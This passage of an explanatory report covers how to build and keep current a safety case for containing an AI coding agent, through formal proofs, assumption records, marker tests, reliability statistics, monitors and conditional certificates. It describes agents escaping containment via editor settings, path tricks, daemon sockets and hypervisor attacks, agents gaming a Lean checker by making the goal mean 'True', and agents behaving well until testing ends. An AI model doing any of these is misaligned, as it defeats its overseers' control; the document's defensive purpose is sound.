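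Π(σ, a, e, σ′)

on the state before a step, the action requested, the event produced and the state afterwards. For file reads, the condition might be that if e reads a file, the file is in the workspace.

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. An abstract model is short enough to reason about easily, while an implementation model follows the framework's steps in detail. The implementation refines the abstract model if three conditions hold:

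- The two models start in matching states.
- From matching states, whenever the implementation takes a step for action a, the abstract model can take a step for the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
- If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching implementation step obeys the implementation's policy.

By the soundness theorem, if the abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and the implementation refines it, then the implementation also obeys its own policy for every sequence. Whatever AI chose the actions in a run of the implementation, we can replay them one at a time in the abstract model because the starting states match. Every step of the replay obeys the abstract policy, so every step of the original run obeys the implementation's policy.

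A corollary extends the result to the deployed system. If every externally visible effect of the running software corresponds to an event in the implementation model, then every visible effect obeys the policy. The theorem cannot establish this correspondence because it concerns only the models.

### PocketFlow and the list that stayed empty

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework that offers agents four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read only paths under the workspace root, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps.

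Writing the models and proofs usually takes the most effort in such work, so they built a pipeline in which language models do it. They ran it four times across two workflows, one with an agent that reads files and one with an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process.

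In the pipeline's normal mode, the language model writes the safety property without access to the framework's code. With access, it might write a property that merely describes what the code already does, which the code could never violate. The pipeline also checks that removing a proof's essential content or introducing a plausible error makes the proof fail. These checks should reject a property so weak that anything satisfies it.

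The retrieval workflow keeps a list of the documents the agent has read, all of which should be approved. The template for safety properties had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. When the language model could not see the code, it used the tool-call list for documents and proved the useful property under the wrong name. When it could see the code, it distinguished documents from tool calls and left the tool-call list empty. Dafny then proved that every call on the list was approved, which is true of an empty list whatever the agent reads. The existing checks missed this, so Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each list can contain something.

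The same mistake is possible in a proof about the example deployment. For example, if the editor in the model never starts any programs, it is easy to prove that every program the editor starts is approved.

A property can also be too weak when its lists are full. The published theorem requires every path the agent reads to start with the workspace root. If the code compares plain text and the root is `/project`, it would accept `/project/../home/keys`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". It would also accept a link in the workspace that leads to a file elsewhere. A reviewer has to check whether the framework works out where a path leads before comparing it with the root.

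### Effects that bypass the verified interface

The corollary requires effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney list several things that fall outside the guarantee unless the interface controls them, including direct calls from Python, general access to files or the network, and flaws in the kernel. They recommend adding a sandbox.

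They also warn that an interface with a general shell command is only as safe as the shell. This matters for coding agents, which normally need a shell command. A verified framework could show that it sends every command to the container, which would close the gap in designs where some tools run outside it. But the container would still have to restrict what each command does.

In the example deployment, the editor breaks effect exclusivity even if the framework controls every write. When the agent changes the project's settings, the framework produces a permitted event. If the editor later starts a program because of those settings, the model has no event for the launch, so the containment claim is false even though the theorem is still true.

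The daemon can also break containment if a command in the container can open the daemon's socket, or if a project file causes the editor to send the daemon a request. In either case, the framework has approved only an ordinary command or file write, and the model doesn't cover what the daemon does next.

Adding an event called "the editor starts a program" would not help, because the framework does not control the editor and so cannot refuse the event. The framework could refuse to write settings files, but this has the same limits as making them read-only, including the Rust macros described earlier. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the proof supports the specification S but still needs the domain knowledge W.

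The recommended design makes effect exclusivity much easier to support because its transfer step has a far smaller interface than a framework with a shell.

### A proof for each call

Moon and Varshney verify a fixed policy before the agent starts. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, a design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent must supply a new proof for each tool call. A program called the Airlock holds the tools and credentials. It works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

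The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip. The contract lets the agent commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating. Later it reads a malicious email and tries to send the passport to an address in it. The Airlock detects neither the conflict of interest nor the attack, but it rejects both calls because the agent cannot prove that either one respects the contract.

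A contract includes a condition C that the state must always satisfy. Each tool has a model D, which describes the states that could arise while the tool runs, including states caused by other people and services. For a call with input i, the agent has to prove two things about every state σ that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see:

∃σ′ D(i, σ, σ′)
∀σ′ (D(i, σ, σ′) ⇒ C(σ′))

The lower line means that nothing the model allows during the call breaks the contract. The upper line means that the model allows at least one state. Without the upper line, an input that the model doesn't cover would satisfy the lower line automatically, much as the empty list of tool calls satisfied its property. Finding a proof takes time, so the proof must also account for a limited number of steps by the Airlock's own control routine before the call runs.

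This gives the agent more freedom than a fixed rule would. A limit of €600 a night would keep the trip within budget, but it would rule out a stay with one night at €900 and two at €500, which costs only €1,900 in total. With Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent can book the expensive night if it proves that the trip will stay within budget.

The extra freedom helps little with the transfer step in the example deployment. The condition C could be s = u, meaning that the project's settings are the ones the developer last chose. The agent would mainly have to prove, for a call that copies one file, that the file isn't a settings file. A few lines of ordinary code can check this, and an engineer could verify those lines once.

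The Airlock has to write the statement to be proved itself, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents exploited a system for submitting proofs in Lean, another language with a proof checker, by changing Lean's notation so that the required statement meant "True". To prevent this, the Airlock can build the statement in the checker's internal language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

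### Seven assumptions

The main theorem is that the agreed safety condition holds from when the contract starts until it closes, for every agent and every sequence of requests. The theorem depends on seven assumptions. The last column gives an example of how each could fail if an Airlock ran the transfer step.

| Assumption | In plain words | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Sound checking | Every statement that the checker accepts is true. | A bug makes the checker accept a false proof. |
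| A2: Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that can arise while the tool runs. | Copying a file triggers a formatter that rewrites the settings, and the model omits this. |
| A3: Initialisation and control | The Airlock's control routine starts the contract only in a permitted state and never breaks the contract itself. | The routine starts work without comparing the settings with the developer's. |
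| A4: Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked. | Another file takes the place of the approved one after the check. |
| A5: Fidelity | The recorded state remains a correct description of the world. | Another program changes the settings on disk, but the record still shows the old ones. |
| A6: Adequacy | If the record is correct and satisfies the contract, the world is safe. | The contract protects settings files, but the editor's helper runs a source file. |
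| A7: Isolation | The agent affects the system only through calls that the Airlock runs. | The agent can also write directly to the developer's folder. |

The first four assumptions are enough to show that the recorded state always satisfies the contract. Adding fidelity and adequacy extends this result to the real world.

Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their formal results in Lean and published the code. They have not yet measured whether people can write contracts that express what they want, or whether agents can find the proofs in time at a reasonable cost. An agent that cannot find a proof cannot make the call, and a system that rejected every request would still satisfy the theorem.

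### Why isolation makes the result hold for any agent

Coverage and fidelity concern everything that can happen while a tool runs, including anything the agent does separately during that time. Suppose the agent can write directly to the developer's folder, and it changes the settings while the Airlock copies a harmless file. If the tool's model omits this possibility, coverage fails. If the model includes it, no copy can be proved safe, and even the control routine cannot satisfy A3. If the change doesn't appear in the Airlock's record, fidelity fails too.

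Isolation removes this problem. The agent can still reason, run programs in its own sandbox and submit requests. But only calls that the Airlock runs can change the protected system, and the agent cannot influence a call once it has started.

This covers every agent because nothing the agent computes while a tool runs affects how the world, the record or the tool changes. If the agent's computation were removed from any run, the same changes could still occur, so any state that can arise with an agent present can also arise when no agent is running. The developer can therefore establish coverage and fidelity once, by studying the tools and services without an agent, and then change the agent without repeating that work.

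Even with the agent isolated, the developer still needs the environment assumption about the editor. Other programs keep running when the agent is absent, and an editor might start a program named in a file that the Airlock has just copied. A contract that protects confidential files also has to treat the company that runs the agent's model as a recipient, because that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model.

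The usual way to isolate the agent is to run it in a container or small virtual machine, with no access to the Airlock's files or credentials and no network connection except to its model. The proof therefore depends on the kernel or hypervisor that enforces this separation, and in most deployments nobody has verified either one.

### Capability modules and compatibility

Each contract needs models of the tools it uses. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable capability modules so that these models don't have to be developed from scratch every time. A module describes one part of the world, the record kept of it, what that record means, and the tools that act on it. It also has an "idle" tool, which takes no action and whose model describes what can change while the module waits.

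For example, a payment module keeps a ledger. Before it sends a payment instruction, it records the maximum amount, because the provider may charge the account as soon as the instruction arrives. For instruction j, let r be the limit in the ledger, u the limit the provider issued, and a the amount it has charged. The module maintains

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

for every instruction. If the contract keeps the sum of the recorded limits within a budget B, then

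Σ aⱼ ≤ Σ rⱼ ≤ B

and the total charged also stays within B. The module's developer can prove that the software records each limit before sending the instruction. Whether the provider ever charges more than the limit is a fact about another company's system, and the developer needs evidence for it.

Combining modules requires a compatibility condition. Let E(U) be the changes that can happen in one module's part of the system while its tool U runs, and E(V) the same for tool V in another module. When they run together, the condition is

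E(U and V together) ⇒ E(U) ∧ E(V)

Compatibility means the combination causes no change in either part that the module's own analysis left out. It plays the same role as the check in rely-guarantee reasoning. V is often just the idle tool. For instance, a merchant may charge for an earlier payment while the agent books a hotel. This is compatible if the payment module's idle model includes such charges.

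In the example deployment, one module could cover the project folder and another the CI service. The CI module's idle model might assume that no builds start while it waits. If the developer then installs an editor extension that automatically pushes every change, copying a file into the folder will start a build, so the modules will no longer be compatible even though they share no data.

If the modules are compatible, their separate proofs of coverage and fidelity also apply to the combination. Adequacy still requires an argument about the whole contract. For example, two payment modules could each stay within their own limits but together exceed the family's budget, unless the contract also limits their combined spending.

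### Proved, assigned, mitigated or accepted

Ciliberto and colleagues arrange the remaining conditions in an assurance tree. The claim that the world stays safe is at the top, with the assumptions below it and the conditions that support them further down. The parties mark how they intend to deal with each condition, and a condition can have more than one mark. A small part of the tree for the example deployment might contain these entries:

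| Condition | Mark | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer step never writes a file on the settings list. | Proved | A machine-checked proof about the step's code |
| The repository has no access to stored keys. | Assigned to a party | The repository's administrator maintains the settings and supplies evidence. |
| The editor runs no code from the project folder. | Mitigated | Restricted Mode and tests |
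| The hypervisor confines everything in the virtual machine. | Accepted as a risk | The developer records the remaining doubt and proceeds. |

These marks provide very different amounts of support. An administrator who takes responsibility for the keys may still configure the repository badly. Ciliberto and colleagues note that agreeing to answer for a failure doesn't replace evidence that it won't happen. If the parties accept the risk that one of the theorem's assumptions is false, the theorem remains valid, but its conclusion may not apply to their system.

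The last row is the most serious for the containment claim, because the agent may attack the hypervisor. A developer who accepts that risk should state it next to the top claim. Otherwise, readers who see "proved" in the first row might assume the proof covers the hypervisor too.

### Where verified systems have failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that had machine-checked proofs and kept copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects verified code to the network, disks and other unverified software. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

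Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. In four widely used systems without such proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are larger and were studied with different methods. The result is still good evidence that the proofs worked, since these protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

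Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. In one system, Verdi, the shim used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not handle them safely inside a client's input, so a client could hide extra commands in a single request. An agent also chooses much of the text that passes to unverified software. If a transfer step passed file names to a shell script, for example, the agent might be able to hide a command in a file name, even if a proof covered the code that decides which files to copy.

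In another Verdi bug, code generated from the verified program itself ran out of stack memory and crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover how much memory the program would need.

IronFleet, whose approach Moon and Varshney follow in their Dafny proof, had no shim bugs and the fewest unverified components of the three. All four of its bugs were in its specification and tools. One tool stopped reading Dafny's output before the message that the prover had crashed, so it could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. The specification also did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that detects duplicate requests, and the modified program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never intended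 the specification to cover this.

The bugs were concentrated in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so testers can focus on a small amount of code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the interfaces around the verified code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Their sample was small, and they mainly examined the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in operating systems and other supporting software.

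### The assumptions behind a verified kernel

The seL4 microkernel is a small operating system kernel, the kind of component that enforces isolation. Its correctness proofs cover its C code and, on some processors, the binary code that the machine runs. But nobody has proved the whole Linux kernel correct. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain administrator privileges.

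seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proof:

- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines on ARM processors, which developers have reviewed by hand.
- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines that load the kernel and prepare its initial state.
- **Hardware:** the processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Hardware management:** the kernel handles the processor's caches correctly.
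- **Virtual memory:** the developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory to behave normally. The proof checker cannot confirm that they found them all.
- **Direct memory access:** devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave correctly.
- **Side channels:** for proofs about confidentiality, the model includes every way in which information can leak. The developers know that this is false, because the proof does not cover leaks through timing.

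A reviewer can examine these items much more easily than many thousands of lines of kernel code. The list can also get shorter. For example, on supported processors, an automatic tool checks the compiler's output against the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

The assumptions behind the seL4 proof have to hold on the machine the developer uses. If the developer gave the agent a graphics card that could write directly to memory, the card or its driver might overwrite the kernel, and the proof would no longer apply. The seL4 project also warns that some properties are proved only for certain platforms and configurations. A safety case that cites the proof therefore has to identify the processor, the configuration and the property it relies on.

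In the example deployment, the transfer step is the best candidate for a new proof because it is small and is the kind of custom component that failed in Anthropic's products when standard isolation software did not. Even a simple proof could show that the step writes only approved files and never touches any listed settings file. The editor is a poor candidate because it is large and changes often, and each release would need new evidence that it still matches the model used in the proof.

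The proof of the transfer step would need its own assumption record that gives the exact build the proof covers and the list of settings files it uses. If an update to Git or the editor adds another settings file that can start programs, the list will be incomplete, even though the verified code and its proof have not changed.

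## Testing assumptions before deployment and rechecking them after updates

Each assumption record for the editor, the daemon and the CI service describes an observation that would refute the assumption, but the developer has not yet looked for any of these observations. The right check depends on the assumption. For instance, reading the editor's settings shows that Restricted Mode is on, but not that the editor enforces it. A check covers only the version that the developer examined, and an update may replace that version within weeks.

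### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration inspection | The value of a setting at one moment | That the program obeys the setting, or that nobody will change it | The repository has no stored keys. |
| Source review | Where the code could start a program or open a connection | That the installed program came from this code | An extension starts no other programs. |
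| Marker test | That an outside program acted on a particular file | That it would ignore a file nobody tried | The editor runs nothing when it opens the folder. |
| Fault injection | What happens when a chosen part fails | What happens under faults nobody chose | The review does not begin while an agent process is running. |
| Independent expert testing | That a way out exists, or that these testers did not find one in the time they had | That no way out exists | The hypervisor confines the agent. |
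| Signed build record | Which build the developer has, and who vouches for it | That the build is safe | The installed editor is the one that passed the tests. |

A marker test is the most direct check on surrounding software. The tester writes a harmless program that only adds a line to a log, then names it in the project's settings, where an agent could name a harmful one. If the line appears after the editor opens the folder, the editor ran the program and the assumption is false. An empty log is weaker evidence, because a typing mistake in the settings would also leave it empty, so the tester should repeat the test in a folder that the editor trusts, where the line ought to appear.

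Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose. For example, the developer could keep one of the agent's processes alive after telling the daemon to stop the container, then check that the review does not begin. Singh and colleagues warn against testing convenient faults instead of those a credible adversary would cause. They want testers to document the attacker's access, the trigger, the target and the consequence.

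Expert testers may find a way out that the developer never considered. It is harder to interpret a report that they found nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely that report is for an unsafe system and for an acceptable one:

Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the probability that the testers succeed against an unsafe system, and q₀ is the probability that they succeed against an acceptable one. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, Λ is 1/9, so one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, Λ is 2/3, and the same result reduces the odds by only a third. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows q₁ for a particular editor. The developer can roughly estimate it by hiding known flaws in a test copy and counting how many the testers find, but the estimate applies only to flaws like the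 hidden ones.

A signed build record lets the developer check that the installed file is the one the maker signed. The maker calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The developer then recalculates the hash from the installed file and compares it with the signed one. Some records also identify the source code and the machine that built the file, so the developer can link a review of the source code to the installed program. But an attacker who takes over the build machine may be able to get a valid signature on a harmful program. The file on disk can also differ from the program in memory if an update has arrived since the editor started.

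### A check plan for the example

In this plan, "the daemon" means the one on the workstation. In the recommended design, the agent has a separate daemon inside its virtual machine and may use it freely.

| Assumption | Test | Pass condition | When | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The editor runs nothing from the project folder. | Place markers in every kind of settings, hook and build file the tester can find. Open, view, edit and save files. | No marker runs. The same markers do run in a trusted folder on a disposable machine. | Before first use; after any change to the editor, its extensions or its trust settings; otherwise every 30 days | Close the editor, disconnect the workstation and replace its keys. |
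| The editor contacts no address named in a project file. | Display a file that refers to a picture on the developer's own test server. | The server receives no request from the editor, but does receive one from an ordinary browser. | With the test above | Block the editor's network access and check which files it has displayed. |
| The daemon carries out no request from the agent. | As root in the agent's environment, try every socket and every reachable network address. | No reply of any kind. The same probe gets a reply in a test container that has the socket. | With every new container or virtual machine, change of settings or Docker update | Disconnect the workstation and rebuild it. |
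| The CI service gives builds no stored key. | Run a build that searches for keys and tries to create a branch with its token. | It finds no key, and the service refuses the branch. The same search finds a worthless key in a test repository. | After any change to the settings or the service; otherwise every seven days | Stop all builds, cancel the keys and check where they were used. |
| The CI service uses each temporary machine once. | One build leaves a harmless file, and later builds look for it. | No later build finds the file. | With the test above | Stop all builds until the service or the developer can provide clean machines. |

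When researchers report that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough their detection methods were, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The comparison cases in the plan address thoroughness. Duration matters because a helper program may not act until the editor is idle or restarts. The tester should therefore leave the folder open for about an hour and restart the editor with it open.

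The last test in the plan is the weakest because it can pass even if the CI service never erases anything. A large service has many machines, so a later test build may run on a different one. The developer can repeat the test, but a written commitment from the service may be better evidence.

Seven days is also a long time for a changed CI setting to go unnoticed. The developer can make the search for keys the first step of every build, and stop the build if the search finds one. This step has to be in instructions the agent cannot change, or the agent could delete it.

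### What 300 clean trials show

A single counterexample fails any test in the plan. For some assumptions, the developer may also want to know how often accidents happen. For example, one of the eight assumptions was that the daemon stops every process in the agent's container before the review begins. A tester might stop the container during 300 different pieces of ordinary work and find that no process survives.

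If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, the expression that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also uses. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make 300 clean trials only 5% likely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer, 3/300. Kaur calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to bound the rate at 1%.

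This means that a daemon with a failure rate of 1% or more would have passed less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the developer knew before the test. Even a 1% failure rate is high for a containment mechanism, because the chance of at least one failure in 100 reviews would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

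The trials also have to be independent. If the tester ran 30 tasks ten times each, and repetition never changed the result, there were only 30 independent trials and the bound is nearly 10%.

The bound applies only to use that resembles the trials. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states that changes in how people use a system are a major challenge for every safety argument based on past operation. If the tester used short Python scripts and the agent later compiles a large Rust project with many processes, the 300 trials provide little evidence about that work.

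After a trial fails and the fault is fixed, assessors can keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. This is more conservative than restarting the count from zero, according to a result by Littlewood and Wright cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). In the calculation above, one failure raises the total number of trials needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473. When assessors cannot tell from the logs what kind of failure occurred, they can calculate their confidence under each possibility and use the lowest result, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) does.

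### When the agent looks for the failure

Clean trials, like a popular editor's record of ordinary use, don't rule out failures that an agent can cause by deliberately creating conditions testers would almost never meet by chance. If a process survives the stop command in only one of 100,000 equally likely combinations of circumstances, the daemon has a 99.7% chance of passing all 300 trials.

The agent may not even need to know the combination in advance. If it can experiment with a copy of the software, k random attempts will find the combination with probability

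1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which is 63% after 100,000 attempts and 95% after 300,000. Testers who sample at random need just as many. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), finding a condition that occurs with frequency ε, with probability at least 1 − η, takes about ln(1/η)/ε random queries. But testers have to finish before deployment, while the agent can spread its attempts over months. An agent that can read the daemon's source code may need far fewer.

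An agent can also behave well until the tests are over. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a better statistical test cannot solve this problem by itself if approval is permanent and nobody inspects what happens afterwards. An adversary that acts normally until approval will pass exactly as often as a harmless system. Continued monitoring helps if the monitor can withdraw approval. In one of Singh's experiments, such a monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 opportunities, although the agents also carried out fewer tasks. The monitor counts violations, so some must happen before it acts. That may be acceptable for minor errors, but not when the first violation could be the theft of a publishing key.

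The developer should test the surrounding software, such as the editor that opens the agent's projects, with hostile files written by testers. The results of these tests do not depend on whether the agent is hiding something. Watching the editor open 300 of the agent's own projects would be much weaker evidence, because a well-behaved agent would produce a clean result even if the editor had flaws.

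### Monitoring while the agent runs

A monitor can catch some failures that the tests missed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on replacing components in robots and other AI systems, follows an earlier survey in separating enforcement, which blocks or changes an unsafe action, from verification, which detects a violation afterwards. Detection alone is enough to prevent harm only if

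detection time + response time < time until the harm is done

A program might need less than a second to copy a key and send it away. If the monitor takes one second to raise an alarm and two more to close the editor, the key is no longer secret. The alarm is still useful, because the developer can cancel the key before anyone uses it. To keep the key secret, the monitor would have to block the program from starting or from connecting to the network.

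| What the monitor observes | Likely delay | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The editor or one of its helpers starts a program that is not on the developer's list. | Usually a second or less | Stop the program and close the editor. |
| The agent's virtual machine tries to connect to the workstation's daemon. | None, if a firewall blocks the attempt | Pause the virtual machine. |
| Somebody uses a worthless key that the developer left in the organisation's account as a trap. | Minutes or hours, depending on the service's logs | Stop all builds and cancel the real keys. |
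| The hash of the installed editor differs from the tested one. | None, if the check runs before the editor starts | Do not open the project folder. |

A monitor that watches only for new programs will miss violations involving programs already on the list, such as a code checker that loads a rules file written by the agent. The marker tests have to cover this case, or the developer has to turn the checker off.

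The developer also needs to choose a safe state before anything goes wrong. Stopping the agent is not enough once its code may be running on the workstation. In the example deployment's safe state, the virtual machine is paused, the transfer step is off, the editor is closed, the workstation is offline and no CI builds are running. Pausing the virtual machine is better than shutting it down because its memory may contain evidence of what happened.

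Singh and colleagues argue that a robot's stop command is not independent if it waits in the same queue as the blocked software, and that recovery should not silently restore unsafe permissions. Both points also apply here, so the monitor should run under a different account from the editor, and a person should have to approve the restart. The deployment should also enter the safe state if the monitor stops reporting.

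### Conditional safety certificates

If only one assumption has lost its support, conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) allow a system to switch to a weaker guarantee, prepared in advance by experts, instead of shutting down completely. Schneider and Trapp showed in 2013 how to specify these certificates and evaluate them while a system is running. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) groups ConSerts with related work, including Rushby's "runtime certification", which moves part of the checking from design to runtime.

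A ConSert contains several guarantees and the conditions for each, whereas a conventional certificate covers one fixed set of conditions. *WAP* (2021) divides the conditions in a ConSert into demands, which are guarantees that another system has to provide, and runtime evidence, such as a temperature reading. Experts still check the safety argument by hand before issuing the certificate, but software evaluates the conditions later.

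Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* explains how this works in a factory. When machines form a new group, software first combines their certificates to check whether they can in principle work together safely. If they can, monitors determine which guarantees each machine can currently give, using runtime evidence and the other machines' guarantees.

The example deployment could have four prepared variants:

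| Conditions | Guarantee | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| All checks are current. | The full containment claim | Open the agent's work in the editor and push it to CI. |
| Only the editor's checks are out of date. | The containment claim, provided that the editor stays closed | Read the work in a plain text viewer and push it to CI. |
| Only the CI checks are out of date. | The containment claim, provided that nobody pushes | Open the work in the editor. |
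| Anything else | None | Put the deployment in the safe state. |

The last row is necessary because experts cannot prepare a variant for a condition nobody foresaw. The switch also has to happen before an untested version of the editor opens the agent's files, because closing the editor afterwards may be too late. The program that starts the editor should therefore check the conditions before opening it.

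The agent must not be able to supply or alter the runtime evidence, or it could keep the strongest guarantee in force after the conditions for that guarantee had failed. ConSerts were not originally designed for that threat, and the 2015 survey mentions only initial ideas for extending them to security.

### When an earlier check still counts

Suppose the marker tests pass on build A of the editor, and build B then reads project settings earlier, before the developer decides whether to trust the folder. The test result still holds for build A, but it is outdated evidence for a deployment that uses build B.

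*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, July 2026) gives an exact rule for when an AI system may rely on an earlier check. In its main example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks a draft of the form and records that it is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, but it concerns the old draft.

Alglave and Cousot keep a list of events in order. Event i is current evidence for claim c if

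i supports c, and no later event j invalidates i for c

Before taking an action that depends on c, the system must cite current evidence for c. The check fails if a citation does not lead to any recorded event, if no event supports the claim, or if a later event has invalidated the evidence and nothing has replaced it. Permission is a separate requirement, so Oma's confirmation of the first draft does not authorise the agent to act on the second.

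The events for the editor might be:

1. The marker tests pass on build A.
2. The agent changes a source file.
3. The editor updates to build B.
4. The developer asks to open the project folder.

Event 2 does not invalidate the tests, because they are evidence about how the editor treats anything the agent writes. Event 3 does invalidate them, so the developer should not open the folder in the editor until build B has passed the tests.

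The developer has to decide which events invalidate which evidence. If it counts new builds but not extensions that update themselves, it will rely on outdated tests. Earlier results for build A may also no longer hold after a rollback from build B, because build B may have changed settings that build A reads. Repeating the tests is usually easier than working out whether the old results still apply.

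The rule also fails if a change never reaches the list. In another version of the passport example, Oma edits the form before the agent marks it ready, and nothing records the edit. The guard, the program that allows or refuses the action, receives the same information whether or not she did, so it must accept both cases or reject both. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can be right in every case only if its observations differ whenever the correct decisions differ. In this example, the guard needs a service that reports edits, because further analysis of the old events cannot reveal Oma's edit.

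A guard for the editor should likewise calculate the hashes of the editor and its extensions each time, rather than rely on a log entry that build A is installed. When the observations are consistent with several possibilities, a sound guard accepts an action only if it would be acceptable in all of them. A guard that applied this rule strictly to a hosted CI service would accept almost no earlier test, because the service could have changed since the test without any visible sign. The seven-day expiry in the check plan is a compromise, and the safety case should state the risk that remains.

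Alglave and Cousot have checked parts of their theory in Lean and built a software library that applies the rule. The library derives what follows from the facts and policies a developer supplies, but it cannot check whether those facts and policies are correct.

### From a changed version to the affected claims

The assumption records already link each assumption to the claims that depend on it. To find out what an update affects, the developer also needs to link each version to the evidence about it, and that evidence to an assumption. A program can then trace a new editor build, for example, to the marker tests, then to the assumption that the editor runs nothing from the folder, and finally to the containment claim.

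Version numbers are not the only things that matter. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates changes to the assessed system from changes in how people use it and in how assessors judge the results. Each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. For the example deployment, the triggers for a new review should include:

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to do |
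|---|---|---|
| A new editor build, extension or trust setting | Both editor tests | Read the release notes, add any new markers and repeat the tests. |
| A new kind of settings file in Git or a programming tool | The list of files that the transfer step refuses to copy | Revise the list, then repeat the proof and the marker tests. |
| A project in a new programming language | Tests that covered only the old language's tools | Add markers for the new tools. |
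| A new way of recording marker results | The empty logs from later tests | Repeat the comparison tests, in which the markers should run. |
| A more capable model behind the agent | Expert testing and human review | Repeat both against harder attacks. |
| A newly published attack | Any assumption that the attack contradicts | Reproduce the attack with a harmless marker. |

A new model does not affect proofs that hold for every agent. But a reviewer who could spot one model's harmful changes may miss a stronger model's, and the stronger model may breach a hypervisor that expert testers could not.

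*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends similar triggers for AI developers: model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. It warns that without such upkeep, even a well-constructed safety case "degrades silently".

### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is one that its owners update with evidence from the running system. In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* listed as an open research question when and how to update a safety case after deployment. Two months later, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system that would partly automate this work. It would connect claims to measurements called safety performance indicators and automatically check whether the argument still matched the latest information about the AI system.

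*ACCESS* (2024) gives a small, earlier example from robotics, a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. One claim concerned random hardware faults in the sensors, which a conventional safety case cannot detect during operation. The researchers connected the claim to a model that receives the sensors' current readings, so software could re-evaluate the claim while the vehicle was in use.

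Larger systems are harder to recheck. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies several obstacles, including too much live data, the difficulty of automatically revising an argument when an AI system's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards. *Governed Capability Evolution* addresses the narrower problem of replacing one software component with another. It adds compatibility checks and allows the system to return to the old component. An expiry date, such as the three-month limit on RobotCorp's claim, is cruder but needs no special software.

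For the example deployment, software should be able to withdraw a claim but not restore it. A program can reliably detect that a hash has changed or a date has passed, but it is much less reliable at judging whether a feature in the release notes creates a new way for the editor to run code. If the old markers do not cover that feature, an unsafe build could pass all of them, so a person should look at what changed before restoring the claim.

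### Pinned versions and security updates

The simplest way to keep evidence current is to prevent updates by pinning a program to an exact version, usually identified by its hash. Singh and colleagues warn that without version pinning and scripts for repeating a test, "evidence decays".

However, pinning also preserves flaws. Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws that researchers reported in July 2026, but anyone who had pinned an earlier version still had those flaws. A pinned Linux kernel could still contain the flaw that researchers disclosed in April. Publication makes an old flaw more dangerous, because an agent may learn about it from the public report instead of having to discover it.

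The developer's response should depend on how the flaw affects the safety case:

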